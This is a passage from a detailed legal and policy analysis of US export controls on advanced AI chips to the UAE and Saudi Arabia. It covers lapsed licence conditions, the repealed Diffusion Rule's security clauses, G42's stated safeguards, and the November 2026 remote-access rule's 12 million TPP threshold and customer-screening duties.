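Section 750.7(i) of the EAR suggests otherwise. Under this provision, exporters who shipped goods under a licence, and foreign recipients who agreed to its conditions, "are no longer bound by these conditions" once the goods can be exported without a licence or become eligible for a License Exception. They remain responsible for earlier violations. The 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* shows that the provision was in force before the 2025 approvals.

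The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied the provision to goods already in use. Its *SNAP-R FAQs* covers validated end users, foreign companies BIS has approved in advance to receive certain goods without individual licences. BIS writes that if a change to the control list removes the licence requirement for such goods, the programme's conditions stop applying to both new shipments and the company's "ongoing use" of what it already has.

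In the UAE, this would mean that the conditions ended on 10 July 2026 for the chips G42 had already received under licence and for the licensed chips Microsoft holds there. This is an inference. BIS hasn't published a view, and Covington, Steptoe and Egan and colleagues don't discuss the question in their notes on the rule.

The stronger reading seems to be that the old conditions have ended. § 750.7(i) also covers License Exceptions, many of which depend on the recipient or last only as long as certain facts hold, and nothing in its wording requires an exemption to be permanent or universal. A lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite, because the licence requirement for the UAE still exists and BIS has exempted only certain recipients, in G42's case for a limited period. On this view, a GB300 hasn't become an item that "can be exported" without a licence merely because one buyer is exempt.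 The guidance for validated end users supports this argument, since it concerns goods that no longer need a licence because the control list has changed. A BIS statement could settle the matter either way.

If G42's status lapses in April 2027, BIS can again write conditions into licences for new shipments. The provision contains nothing about reviving old conditions. A single Core42 hall could then contain chips whose conditions ended in July 2026, chips that never had any, and chips with new conditions from 2027. An inspector would need each server's delivery date to know which duties applied to it.

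### What still binds the approved entities

The rest of the EAR still applies. BIS states in the July rule that approval doesn't override part 744, which requires licences for certain users and uses regardless of destination. Covington's examples are a company in the UAE whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and the training of AI models for a Chinese company when the exporter has reason to know that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The UAE's removal from D:4 narrowed part 744 somewhat by ending several restrictions on missile-related uses. The November control on remote access can apply even to chips already installed if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

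These provisions prohibit certain transactions without a licence. They are a poor substitute for a condition requiring a company to report its inventory every quarter, because an operator can comply with all of them without ever telling BIS how many chips it has.

The agreements between the two governments may contain more. BIS describes the licence-free access as consistent with the May 2025 framework. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has said that the UAE signed an intergovernmental assurance agreement and that this led to the design of the Regulated Technology Environment. That is G42's name for the physical and digital controls around its US-made chips. Such an agreement could remain in force after licensing ends because it doesn't depend on a licence. In the remarks that The National reported, however, Al Kaissi doesn't give the agreement's terms or explain what happens if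 someone breaks it.

He was replying to commentators who expected Core42 to relax its controls after the July rule. He wrote that this "makes no sense and is inaccurate", and that Core42 would still implement the environment it had designed, with advice from the US government and from Microsoft, which holds a minority stake in G42. His statement is evidence of the company's intentions, and Core42 has a commercial reason to keep its word because it needs a renewal by April. But he concedes that Core42 is keeping the controls by choice, at least as far as the export rules are concerned.

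In February 2026 G42 made another promise, this one voluntary from the start, announcing a system for tracking its chips cryptographically and verifying who uses them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, telling a House committee that G42 was doing this "on a voluntary basis". He expected the system to let US policymakers see whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's clusters. BIS can penalise a company for breaking a licence condition. If G42 abandons a voluntary system, BIS can refuse to renew its status. That gives G42 a strong incentive to keep the system until April 2027, and a weaker one afterwards if the renewal has no end date. The eight US companies' status already has no end date, although BIS could amend the list.

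BIS could have required regular reports on licence-free shipments to the UAE's approved entities, but decided against it in July. Its November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts US-headquartered companies only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight describe the exception for the UAE's approved entities without mentioning any reporting requirement.

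### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the group the UAE left. The July rule changed only the UAE's status, and in November BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the text of the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's account of the same rule mentions no exemption for Saudi buyers. The strategic AI partnership of November 2025 has not given Saudi Arabia a list of approved entities.

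Humain's suppliers must therefore obtain licences, and the licence conditions continue to apply. If a licence from November 2025 has the usual four-year term, Humain can draw on a fixed quantity until late 2029, and its October 2026 order must either fit within that quantity or be covered by a new licence. A new licence would give BIS a chance to revise the terms as chips and smuggling methods change, which it no longer has with G42 between July 2026 and April 2027.

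The difference also affects US companies. Amazon can bring AI chips to its own data centres in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but an exporter needs one for the processors Amazon is to deploy in Riyadh. BIS can therefore use a licence condition to require a report on the Riyadh servers, but it has no such condition for those in Abu Dhabi, even if the chips and the operator are the same. If BIS later treated Saudi Arabia like the UAE, § 750.7(i) could end Humain's existing conditions too, unless BIS wrote replacements into the new rule.

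## Security conditions on the data centres

The security terms in the Gulf licences are secret, but BIS has published three other sets of conditions. Two cover foreign data centres, including those in the Gulf, and the third covers chips going to China. They show what US officials have thought necessary to prevent chips from being moved or used without authorisation, though the terms of a Gulf licence may differ.

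### The 2024 Validated End User programme

BIS approves some foreign companies in advance as validated end users. The programme used to cover only companies in China and India, but in October 2024 BIS opened it to data centres in any country to which AI chip exports required a licence, except those in Country Group D:5. BIS expected about ten applications.

Applicants had to tell BIS who their current and potential customers were and whether they dealt with companies on US restriction lists. They had to describe the security at each site, the rules for staff access and how much computing each type of use would need. They also needed a plan for keeping out Chinese equipment. BIS's introduction to the rule mentions only "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the binding text covers all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors, which, read literally, includes a Chinese-made power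 supply as well as a Huawei router.

The host government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be safe. The company had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS would then set conditions for that company in its approval letter, such as a ban on access for anyone working for a listed party. The company could use the chips only in its own approved facilities and move them within the country only between those facilities. Twice a year it had to report its inventory, the dates chips arrived, its customers and their use of the computing.

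As with other validated end users, a company's conditions would lapse once the goods no longer needed a licence, but BIS kept the right to review records of earlier shipments.

### The Diffusion Rule's nineteen clauses

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme into universal and national status. Companies from the United States and a list of close partners could apply for universal status, which allowed them to build data centres in most of the world. Companies from other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could apply for national status, which covered one named country.

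The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out the conditions for both. In this summary, "partner countries" means the United States and the other countries on the list, and "China" means all D:5 countries and Macau.

| Clause | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 1. Track record | Show that the company can run a secure data centre, obey export controls and respect human rights, or has a credible plan to do so |
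| 2. Military ties | Have no ties to military or intelligence end users, as the EAR define them |
| 3. Foreign technology | End dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from China; report Chinese joint ventures and investors |
| 4. Chip transfers | Get permission before passing chips to Chinese entities, sanctioned parties or people working for them |
| 5. Moves between countries | Universal status only: give BIS 60 days' notice |
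| 6. Geographic limits | Universal status only: keep at least 75% of AI computing power in partner countries and put no more than 7% in any one other country; US companies must keep at least half in the United States |
| 7. Training | Get permission before training the largest closed models outside partner countries or for customers from elsewhere |
| 8. Model storage | Store those models only in partner countries, or in secure facilities that companies from those countries own or operate |
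| 9. Prohibited uses | Prevent use for weapons, Chinese military or intelligence bodies, and repression |
| 10. Chip accounts | Report purchases, transfers, installations and losses twice a year |
| 11. Records | Keep records for five years, report breaches and cooperate with audits |
| 12. Certification | National status only: the company's government must have an arrangement with the United States |
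| 13. Ownership | Be free of Chinese ownership, control or influence |
| 14. Buildings and systems | Meet US federal security standards and have an outside assessor attest to this every year |
| 15. AI cybersecurity | Log usage, isolate the largest models and limit how fast data can leave |
| 16. Transit | Track shipments, count chips on arrival and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days |
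| 17. Disposal | Wipe and dispose of old chips in a way that others can verify |
| 18. Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access and run a programme against insider threats |
| 19. Enforcement | Face loss of status, refusal of chips or other penalties for a breach |

Under clause 6, Microsoft could have placed at most 7% of its AI computing power in the UAE. Clause 8 would have allowed a US company to store the largest closed models in a hall it operated on the Abu Dhabi campus, but no one could have stored them in a hall that G42 both owned and operated.

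Clause 14 contained most of the physical security requirements. It required compliance with NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, at a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's scheme for approving cloud services. The annual assessor had to have FedRAMP accreditation. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to have procedures against seizure of the chips and mechanisms to detect tampering.

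Clause 15 is mainly about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief can copy weights over a network, so the operator had to set a maximum output rate for every interface that gave access to them. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as a service that only returns the model's answers. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the dividing line would be:

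1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

A chat service that sends each user 200 bytes of text a second would reach that rate with about 315 simultaneous users, so almost any commercial service would have needed the narrow interface.

Clause 18 bars people from unescorted access if they have worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, or for a company on a US sanctions list. Former employees of other Chinese companies would have needed extra vetting.

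Clause 10 provides for a complete account of chips at each facility, but its list of locations leaves out countries that are not partners. On a literal reading, a data hall in Abu Dhabi would have appeared only in the company's total for computing power. The omission is probably a drafting error.

No data centre ever had to meet these requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies an extra eight months, until January 2026, to comply with clauses 14, 15 and 18, but by then it had already decided not to enforce the rule. In November 2026 it removed both the clauses and the data-centre programme, as Holland & Knight report. Until then the clauses remained in the printed regulations, so someone reading them in August 2026 could easily have mistaken them for current requirements.

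### The published terms for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for exports of weaker AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include Nvidia's H200. A Blackwell Ultra processor of the kind G42 and Humain may buy has a TPP of 60,000, almost three times the limit.

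Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing, it must keep military users off the chips. It must also agree not to pass models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

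The rule for chips sold to China requires a description of physical security but sets no standard for the building, whereas the Diffusion Rule specified windows, patrols and a response time. It also doesn't require regular inventories, although BIS could add them to an individual licence. The difference makes sense because the Gulf conditions are meant to keep chips out of China. Once chips have been sold there, the remaining controls can only cover who uses them and for what. The Diffusion Rule's clauses are probably the better guide for the Gulf, where the location of the chips matters much more.

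### The intergovernmental assurance agreement

G42 accepted security commitments before BIS published any of these texts. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) described a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which despite its name is between the two companies, and said they had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

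This conflicts with a statement by Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, that the UAE signed the agreement. The UAE may have signed a related document, or he may have been speaking loosely. Microsoft's description is more reliable on this point because it dates from the announcement and comes from one of the parties. If Microsoft is right, the agreement gives it a claim against G42, but the US government does not necessarily have one against the UAE.

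Some details of how it operates are public. According to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), a joint compliance committee meets every quarter and staff review progress every week. G42 and its affiliates do no business with anyone on the US Consolidated Screening List, which combines the government's lists of restricted parties. That policy is narrower than a ban on Chinese partners, since many Chinese companies aren't on the list.

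Microsoft also wrote that both governments provided "support and oversight". It isn't neutral, because it owns shares in G42 and has a seat on its board. But it needs US approval for its own business in the region, and it could lose that approval if it gave a false account of G42's compliance.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

According to Al Kaissi, the Regulated Technology Environment stems from the assurance agreement and has a physical part that addresses diversion and a logical part that controls access to the systems. Semafor traces G42's interest in secure systems further back, to the US Cloud Act of 2018, which required US technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even if they stored it abroad. The UAE wanted to protect its data from such demands. G42's security measures, which therefore began partly as protection against foreign governments,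 now have to reassure the US government.

In a November 2025 announcement carried by TradeArabia, G42 called the environment "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. On its website, G42 says it developed the environment "under the guidance of" the US and UAE governments. Neither phrase means that BIS inspected and approved the data centres, and Pietsch reported that BIS was then still "engaging" with G42 about the requirements.

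The technical claims are more specific, and most come from Semafor's October 2025 report, which quotes a G42 spokesperson and draws on the outlet's earlier reporting. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* adds G42's claim about NIST standards.

| Claim about G42's data centres | Evidence from outside G42 |
|---|---|
| All hardware comes from Western countries | Semafor reports this but cites no outside inspection; Commerce staff reportedly warned in 2025 that G42 used Huawei equipment |
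| Encryption follows the US standard FIPS 140-2 | Semafor cites no certificate |
| Computing equipment is physically separate from cameras and cooling systems | Semafor cites no outside inspection |
| G42 screens customers, staff and visitors, and employs no Chinese nationals at the sites | Semafor cites no outside inspection |
| Sensors and software monitor activity inside the data centres in real time | Semafor cites no outside inspection |
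| Controls align with NIST 800-53 "principles" | Middle East AI News repeats G42's statement |
| G42 does no business with parties on the US screening list | Microsoft, a shareholder, confirms the policy |
| Both governments guided the design | Microsoft confirms that both governments helped to shape the assurance agreement |

In February 2026, the US official Jacob Helberg praised G42 for its proposal to track its chips. The company had not yet put the proposal into practice, so his praise doesn't fill the gaps in this table. Combs also quotes him as saying that the UAE "has worked to address" US concerns about particular dealings with China. This suggests that the UAE responds to complaints, but it isn't evidence of physical or network security at the data centres. Al Kaissi attributes the phrase "gold standard" to the State Department, but he and G42 also use it themselves.

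Some of the claims are weaker than they sound. Alignment with the "principles" of NIST 800-53 falls short of clause 14, which required certified compliance and an annual outside assessment. FIPS 140-2 has four security levels, and Semafor's phrase "military-level" doesn't specify which one. NIST publishes certificates for products that meet the standard, so an outsider could check the claim if G42 named its products. "Western" hardware presumably means hardware from Western suppliers, since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

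Separating computing from building systems prevents an attacker who takes over a camera or cooling controller from using a shared network to reach the servers. Such devices often have poor security. An inspector could check the separation by tracing the cables and testing the networks, which would require access to the building but not to customers' data.

G42's ban on Chinese nationals also differs from clause 18, which excluded people based on their former employers. A Chinese citizen who had never worked for a Chinese organisation could have passed under clause 18 but can't work at G42's sites. Clause 18 would have barred a European who had spent ten years at Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List. G42's nationality ban wouldn't exclude that person, though its wider staff screening may.

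G42 told Semafor that it had built its security "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions", which suggests that its earlier, Biden-era licences contained security conditions. The controls it describes also overlap with Supplement No. 10's requirements on staff vetting, Chinese equipment, monitoring and NIST standards. The Gulf licences may well have similar terms, but G42 could equally have designed its controls around the published rules.

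### Huawei and other Chinese suppliers

G42 has promised to give up Chinese technology and investments, but accounts differ on what it promised and when. Semafor writes that G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit says G42 promised to divest from Huawei and that this cleared the way for Microsoft's investment. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies.

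G42 could keep a promise to stop buying Chinese equipment without removing what it already had. In 2025, Commerce staff reportedly warned about equipment in use, which doesn't necessarily contradict G42's claim that it had stopped buying. But the warning conflicts with the claim that all the hardware is Western, unless that claim covers only the data centres with US chips. An inventory of each building, including routers and cameras, would show which account is right.

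Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit. As reported, the promise covers only future purchases from one supplier, so Humain could still buy from other Chinese companies or rent computing power that runs on Huawei chips. BIS could close these gaps through conditions in Humain's licences, and may already have done so. It has less power over G42 while G42 can import chips without a licence.

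Smith said in November 2025 that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions" to obtain its licences for the UAE. He didn't say what they were, and Microsoft has an interest in reassuring Washington. People familiar with the United States' agreements with the two Gulf states told Bloomberg that the agreements contained terms against diversion, but wouldn't describe the conditions for G42 and Humain.

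### How well the controls fit the risks

Chips are easier to steal from a lorry or a warehouse than from a data centre with guards, intrusion alarms and windowless halls, so clause 16 required tracking in transit and a count on arrival. The count has to be precise, because an inventory of G42's 35,000 Blackwell Ultra processors that was 99% accurate could miss 350. Two hundred of these processors would fit in three racks and have a combined TPP of 12 million, the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

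Guards don't prevent resale, because the owner can send chips out with valid paperwork. Clause 4 required permission for certain transfers, and clauses 10 and 17 required accounts of losses and verifiable disposal. But the operator supplies those accounts. If it records working processors as broken and then sells them, its records will still be consistent, and only someone who checks the chips listed as scrapped will notice. Such a sale would be illegal if the buyer were an unlisted company in the UAE, because an approved entity there still needs a licence to transfer chips to one, but BIS would have to detect it.

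Vetting, access rules and usage logs guard against insiders, but they work best against junior staff and visitors. A background check can't rule out that someone will later take a bribe or give in to threats, and the people who run the logs may be able to alter them. The most senior insiders are even harder to control. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser. There is no public evidence that he has misused US chips, but because he holds both posts, any assurances the UAE government gives about G42 are not an independent check on the company.

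The same difficulty arises with seizure. Clause 14 required procedures to prevent it, but a company's procedures would not stop its own government from taking over a data centre. The United States could refuse to send more chips, spare parts or software. That would hurt over time but would not bring back the hardware.

Encryption, network separation and output limits make it harder to steal model weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator with enough access may then be able to copy them. A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, even through the narrow interface that clause 15 required. Neither method involves moving chips, so even a perfect chip inventory would not reveal it.

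Locks and alarms also don't stop a customer from renting the chips legitimately and using them on behalf of a Chinese company. To prevent that, the operator has to know who its customers are working for.

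## Screening the customers who rent computing power

A company in Shenzhen can rent AI chips in Abu Dhabi, train a model on them over a network and download the result. The chips never move, so an inspector counting them would find nothing wrong. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) starts from the same situation and concludes that having servers in a friendly country is no longer enough to comply with US law.

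Such rentals were already a large business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country. According to the article, some of the chips were probably smuggled into China as well, though it was unclear why anyone would bother when renting seemed legal.

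### The headquarters rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets a licence requirement for restricted companies, which are those with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, so a Gulf operator can't look only for Chinese owners. For example, a software firm in Dubai is a restricted company if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beirut.

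In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said that the headquarters rule's licence requirement had remained fully in force after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Some exporters may have thought that the requirement had lapsed with the Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* gives BIS's reason, which was that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR didn't have to stop using or servicing their chips.

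The guidance didn't settle whether the headquarters rule covers renting. The rule applies to exports "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters. Many companies took this to mean an entity that buys or receives the chips, which would exclude tenants. In November 2026, BIS rejected that reading in its introduction to the new rule. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wrote that the phrase had always covered a restricted company that was the direct or indirect purchaser, or that remotely used more than half of a data centre's total computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the rule under BIS's interpretation to report themselves.

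Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. BIS has a reasonable argument about the wording, since "for" is broader than "to" and a data hall built to serve one Chinese tenant is built for that tenant in the ordinary sense. But BIS had also told cloud providers that the EAR did not cover selling computing capacity. An operator who relied on that advice could reasonably object to learning three years later that its supplier needed a licence.

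The 50% test mainly affects small sites. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 Blackwell Ultra processors in a small hall, it is the main user, even though those 60 have a combined TPP of only 3.6 million. In a hall with G42's 35,000 processors, it would have to rent more than 17,500 to meet the test. The November rule covers large data centres in which restricted companies are minority tenants.

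### The 12 million threshold

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so BIS applies it while still collecting comments. Its main provision on renting, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced computing items are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. No License Exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Katten notes that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to restricted companies, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get approval to rent the strongest chips than to buy them.

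In hardware, the threshold looks like this:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 759 |
| Blackwell Ultra processor in a GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| GB300 module with two processors | 120,000 | 101 |
| Full GB300 rack with 72 processors | 4,320,000 | 3 |

National Law Review puts the threshold at 758 H100s, 223 B300 processors or four GB300 racks. The difference of one H100 comes from rounding. The difference in racks matters more, because a customer who rents three racks is over the threshold on one calculation and under it on the other. The article uses a TPP of 54,000 per processor, which is apparently the figure for the slower B300 Nvidia sells in ordinary eight-processor servers. Nvidia rates the processors in GB300 racks higher, so three racks should be enough to exceed the threshold. An operator should get the TPP of its exact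 product from the supplier before signing such a contract.

Two hundred and one processors are less than 0.6% of the 35,000 that G42 may have received permission to buy in November 2025. They draw about 0.4 megawatts, while BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A Gulf operator therefore can't limit its screening to a few very large tenants.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If the UAE breaks up its 5-gigawatt campus into smaller sites, as Reuters reported, and connects them in this way, BIS will count them as one.

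Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule leaves unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds different customers together. In the rule's introduction, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If BIS counts customers together, two unrelated Chinese tenants with 101 processors each would exceed the threshold. If it counts them separately, an operator with 35,000 processors could rent 200 to each of 175 Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24. None of them would come near half of the total, so the headquarters rule wouldn't apply either.

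### Customers acting for someone else

The phrase "to or for" extends the rule beyond the company that signs the contract. According to BIS's introduction, as Holland & Knight quote it, the rule also applies when an unrestricted customer trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company.

"Providing" could be read broadly. Suppose a European company rents 300 Blackwell Ultra processors in Riyadh to train a translation model, which it sells to customers in many countries, including a retailer in Shanghai. The European company is providing a model to a restricted company, even though it isn't working for the retailer in any ordinary sense. BIS's introduction, read literally, would require a licence. BIS may have meant only large or deliberate arrangements, but an operator can't safely assume so.

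The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the company that has the chips needs a licence even if it took no part in importing them. An exporter who ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that such a change later would need BIS's permission. BIS can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for specified items, which would let it act on intelligence about a particular data centre.

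Finished foreign goods are often exempt from US controls if their US content is small enough. Section 744.24 removes that exemption for anyone who knows that the finished product will serve a prohibited use. This rule also covers a server made in Taiwan with Nvidia chips and shipped to the Gulf.

### What the exporter has to ask

An exporter breaks section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which under the EAR includes being aware that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the exporter must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The information must cover whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any customers. According to National Law Review, BIS included ownership so that companies can't avoid the rule through restructurings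 or spin-offs.

If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, and the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. Suppliers therefore can't protect themselves by asking no questions, and G42 and Humain need to show their suppliers how they screen customers in order to keep receiving chips.

It is not yet settled how much Gulf cloud providers must show their suppliers. A supplier might accept a description of the screening procedure and a signed statement that no restricted company exceeds the threshold, or it might demand a list of customers and their owners. Many Gulf tenants will dislike being listed, particularly government bodies that chose a local provider to keep their data away from foreign companies. Nvidia and the server makers will probably set the practical standard, because they face penalties if they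 ask for too little.

### Existing tenants and recommender systems

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS can take 90 days or longer to process an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

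BIS is vague about the penalty for missing it, mentioning only "future export restrictions". WilmerHale adds that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift, and doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

Section 744.24 exempts computing that restricted companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content. A Chinese online shop could rent a thousand processors in Abu Dhabi to decide which shoes to show its customers, but not to write shoe descriptions, because systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its own checks to BIS.

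Katten found that part of BIS's introduction contradicts the binding text, which exempts operators serving recommender systems. The introduction says these operators may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The exemption is also hard to enforce, because the same processors can run a recommender and later train a chatbot, and only someone who could examine the software or the pattern of use could tell the difference.

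### A customer with a parent in Shenzhen

Suppose Core42 receives a request from a small AI company in Dubai for four full GB300 racks. These contain 288 processors with a combined TPP of 17.28 million, well over the threshold. A holding company in Singapore owns 60% of the Dubai company. A Luxembourg company owns 60% of the Singapore company, and a Shenzhen company owns 60% of the Luxembourg company.

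The customer's trade licence shows an address in Dubai, and its share register shows an owner in Singapore. Neither place is in Group D:5, so Core42 will accept the customer if it checks no further. The Singapore company belongs to a Luxembourg company, whose owner is in Shenzhen, so Core42 has to check two more levels of ownership to find the link to China.

At that point it could still make a mistake. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company's economic interest in the customer:

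0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

The Shenzhen company has a majority at every step, so it can choose the directors of the Luxembourg company and through them control the other two, even though this looks like a minority investment. That makes it the customer's ultimate parent, so Core42 needs a licence before it provides the racks. If the Shenzhen company held only 30% of the Luxembourg company, the answer would depend on whether it had control in some other way, such as through a shareholder agreement. Holland & Knight think BIS's screening note requires companies to consider control as well as ownership.

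Core42, its chip supplier and BIS would learn very different amounts about this customer:

| Stage | Core42 | Chip supplier | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sells the chips | Existing customers' owners and declared uses | What Core42 tells it about its screening and customers' owners | Nothing, if the supplier decides that no licence is needed |
| Dubai company signs the contract after delivery | The chain of owners, if Core42 follows it to the end | Nothing until Core42 orders more chips | Nothing, unless Core42 applies for a licence |
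| Dubai company uses the racks | How heavily it uses them, but perhaps not for whom | Nothing | Nothing, unless it investigates or someone reports the use |

BIS can punish a violation, but it has less information about it than the supplier or Core42 does. It can ask the supplier for the screening records, but those describe Core42's customers when the supplier sold the chips. BIS therefore depends almost entirely on Core42's own file on the customer.

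That file is less useful if the company in Dubai really is Emirati-owned but is training a model for a client in Shenzhen, because an ownership search would not reveal the client. Katten recommends that operators require customers to declare what they will use the computing for, forbid resale and use by restricted companies, and reserve the right to inspect and suspend the service. These terms give an operator grounds to act on a suspicion, but they don't reveal who will receive the model, and a customer willing to hide its client will sign them anyway.

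### Approved entities in the UAE and licensed buyers in Saudi Arabia

Core42's status as an approved entity doesn't exempt it from the new control on data centres, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Other buyers in the UAE need licences, which BIS presumes it will grant.

An exporter can therefore ship to Core42 without a licence only after checking how Core42 screens its tenants. For new shipments, this restores one of the duties that BIS dropped in July 2026, but not all of them. Nobody has to tell BIS how many chips Core42 has.

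WilmerHale notes that the rule also applies to data centres that US-headquartered companies operate abroad, so US companies in the UAE are not exempt. If Microsoft exports servers to its own Abu Dhabi data centre, it is both the exporter and the operator, so it has to check its own screening of customers. A second company checks that screening only if an outside supplier ships the servers.

BIS's new reading of "for an entity" could also limit the licence-free route, which requires all end users to be approved entities. BIS traditionally didn't count tenants as end users, but it now calls a restricted company that rents most of a data centre the "remote end user". If BIS applied that term to other tenants, new chips for a Core42 hall could require a licence when a company that isn't an approved entity rents more than half of the hall. BIS hasn't taken this position, and the presumption of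 approval would soften the effect, but such data centres normally rent to large tenants.

Suppliers to Humain in Saudi Arabia already need a licence because of the destination, and section 744.24 also applies. When BIS reviews an application, it can examine Humain's customers and set a stricter limit than 12 million TPP or forbid restricted tenants. It is not known whether BIS has done so. If Humain later wants to rent chips to a restricted company above the threshold, it needs permission for the change of use, even though its supplier had a licence for the original shipment. The US client that plans to take most of Humain's Vera Rubin capacity is presumably not a restricted company, but under BIS's reading of "for", Humain should ask whether the client provides models to one.

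The monthly reporting requirement that BIS introduced in November doesn't apply to either Gulf state. It covers only chips that companies with a US headquarters or a US parent receive without a licence in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS receives these details by the first business day of the month after shipment.

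The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower position in the export control system. The UAE could lose its place in Country Group A:5, so its government has its own reason to find out who is renting chips in Abu Dhabi.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the country tiers, the special status for data centres and its screening clauses, and two License Exceptions, one of which covered small orders. It kept both a separate License Exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide rule that brings foreign-made advanced chips under US control.

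It also removed entry 4E091, which would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS now relies more on controlling the computing power used to produce them. If a tenant in Abu Dhabi trains a model on 150 Blackwell Ultra processors and sends the weights to a company in Shenzhen, section 744.24 doesn't require a licence, because the computing power is below the threshold.

### Objections from industry, and gaps in the rule

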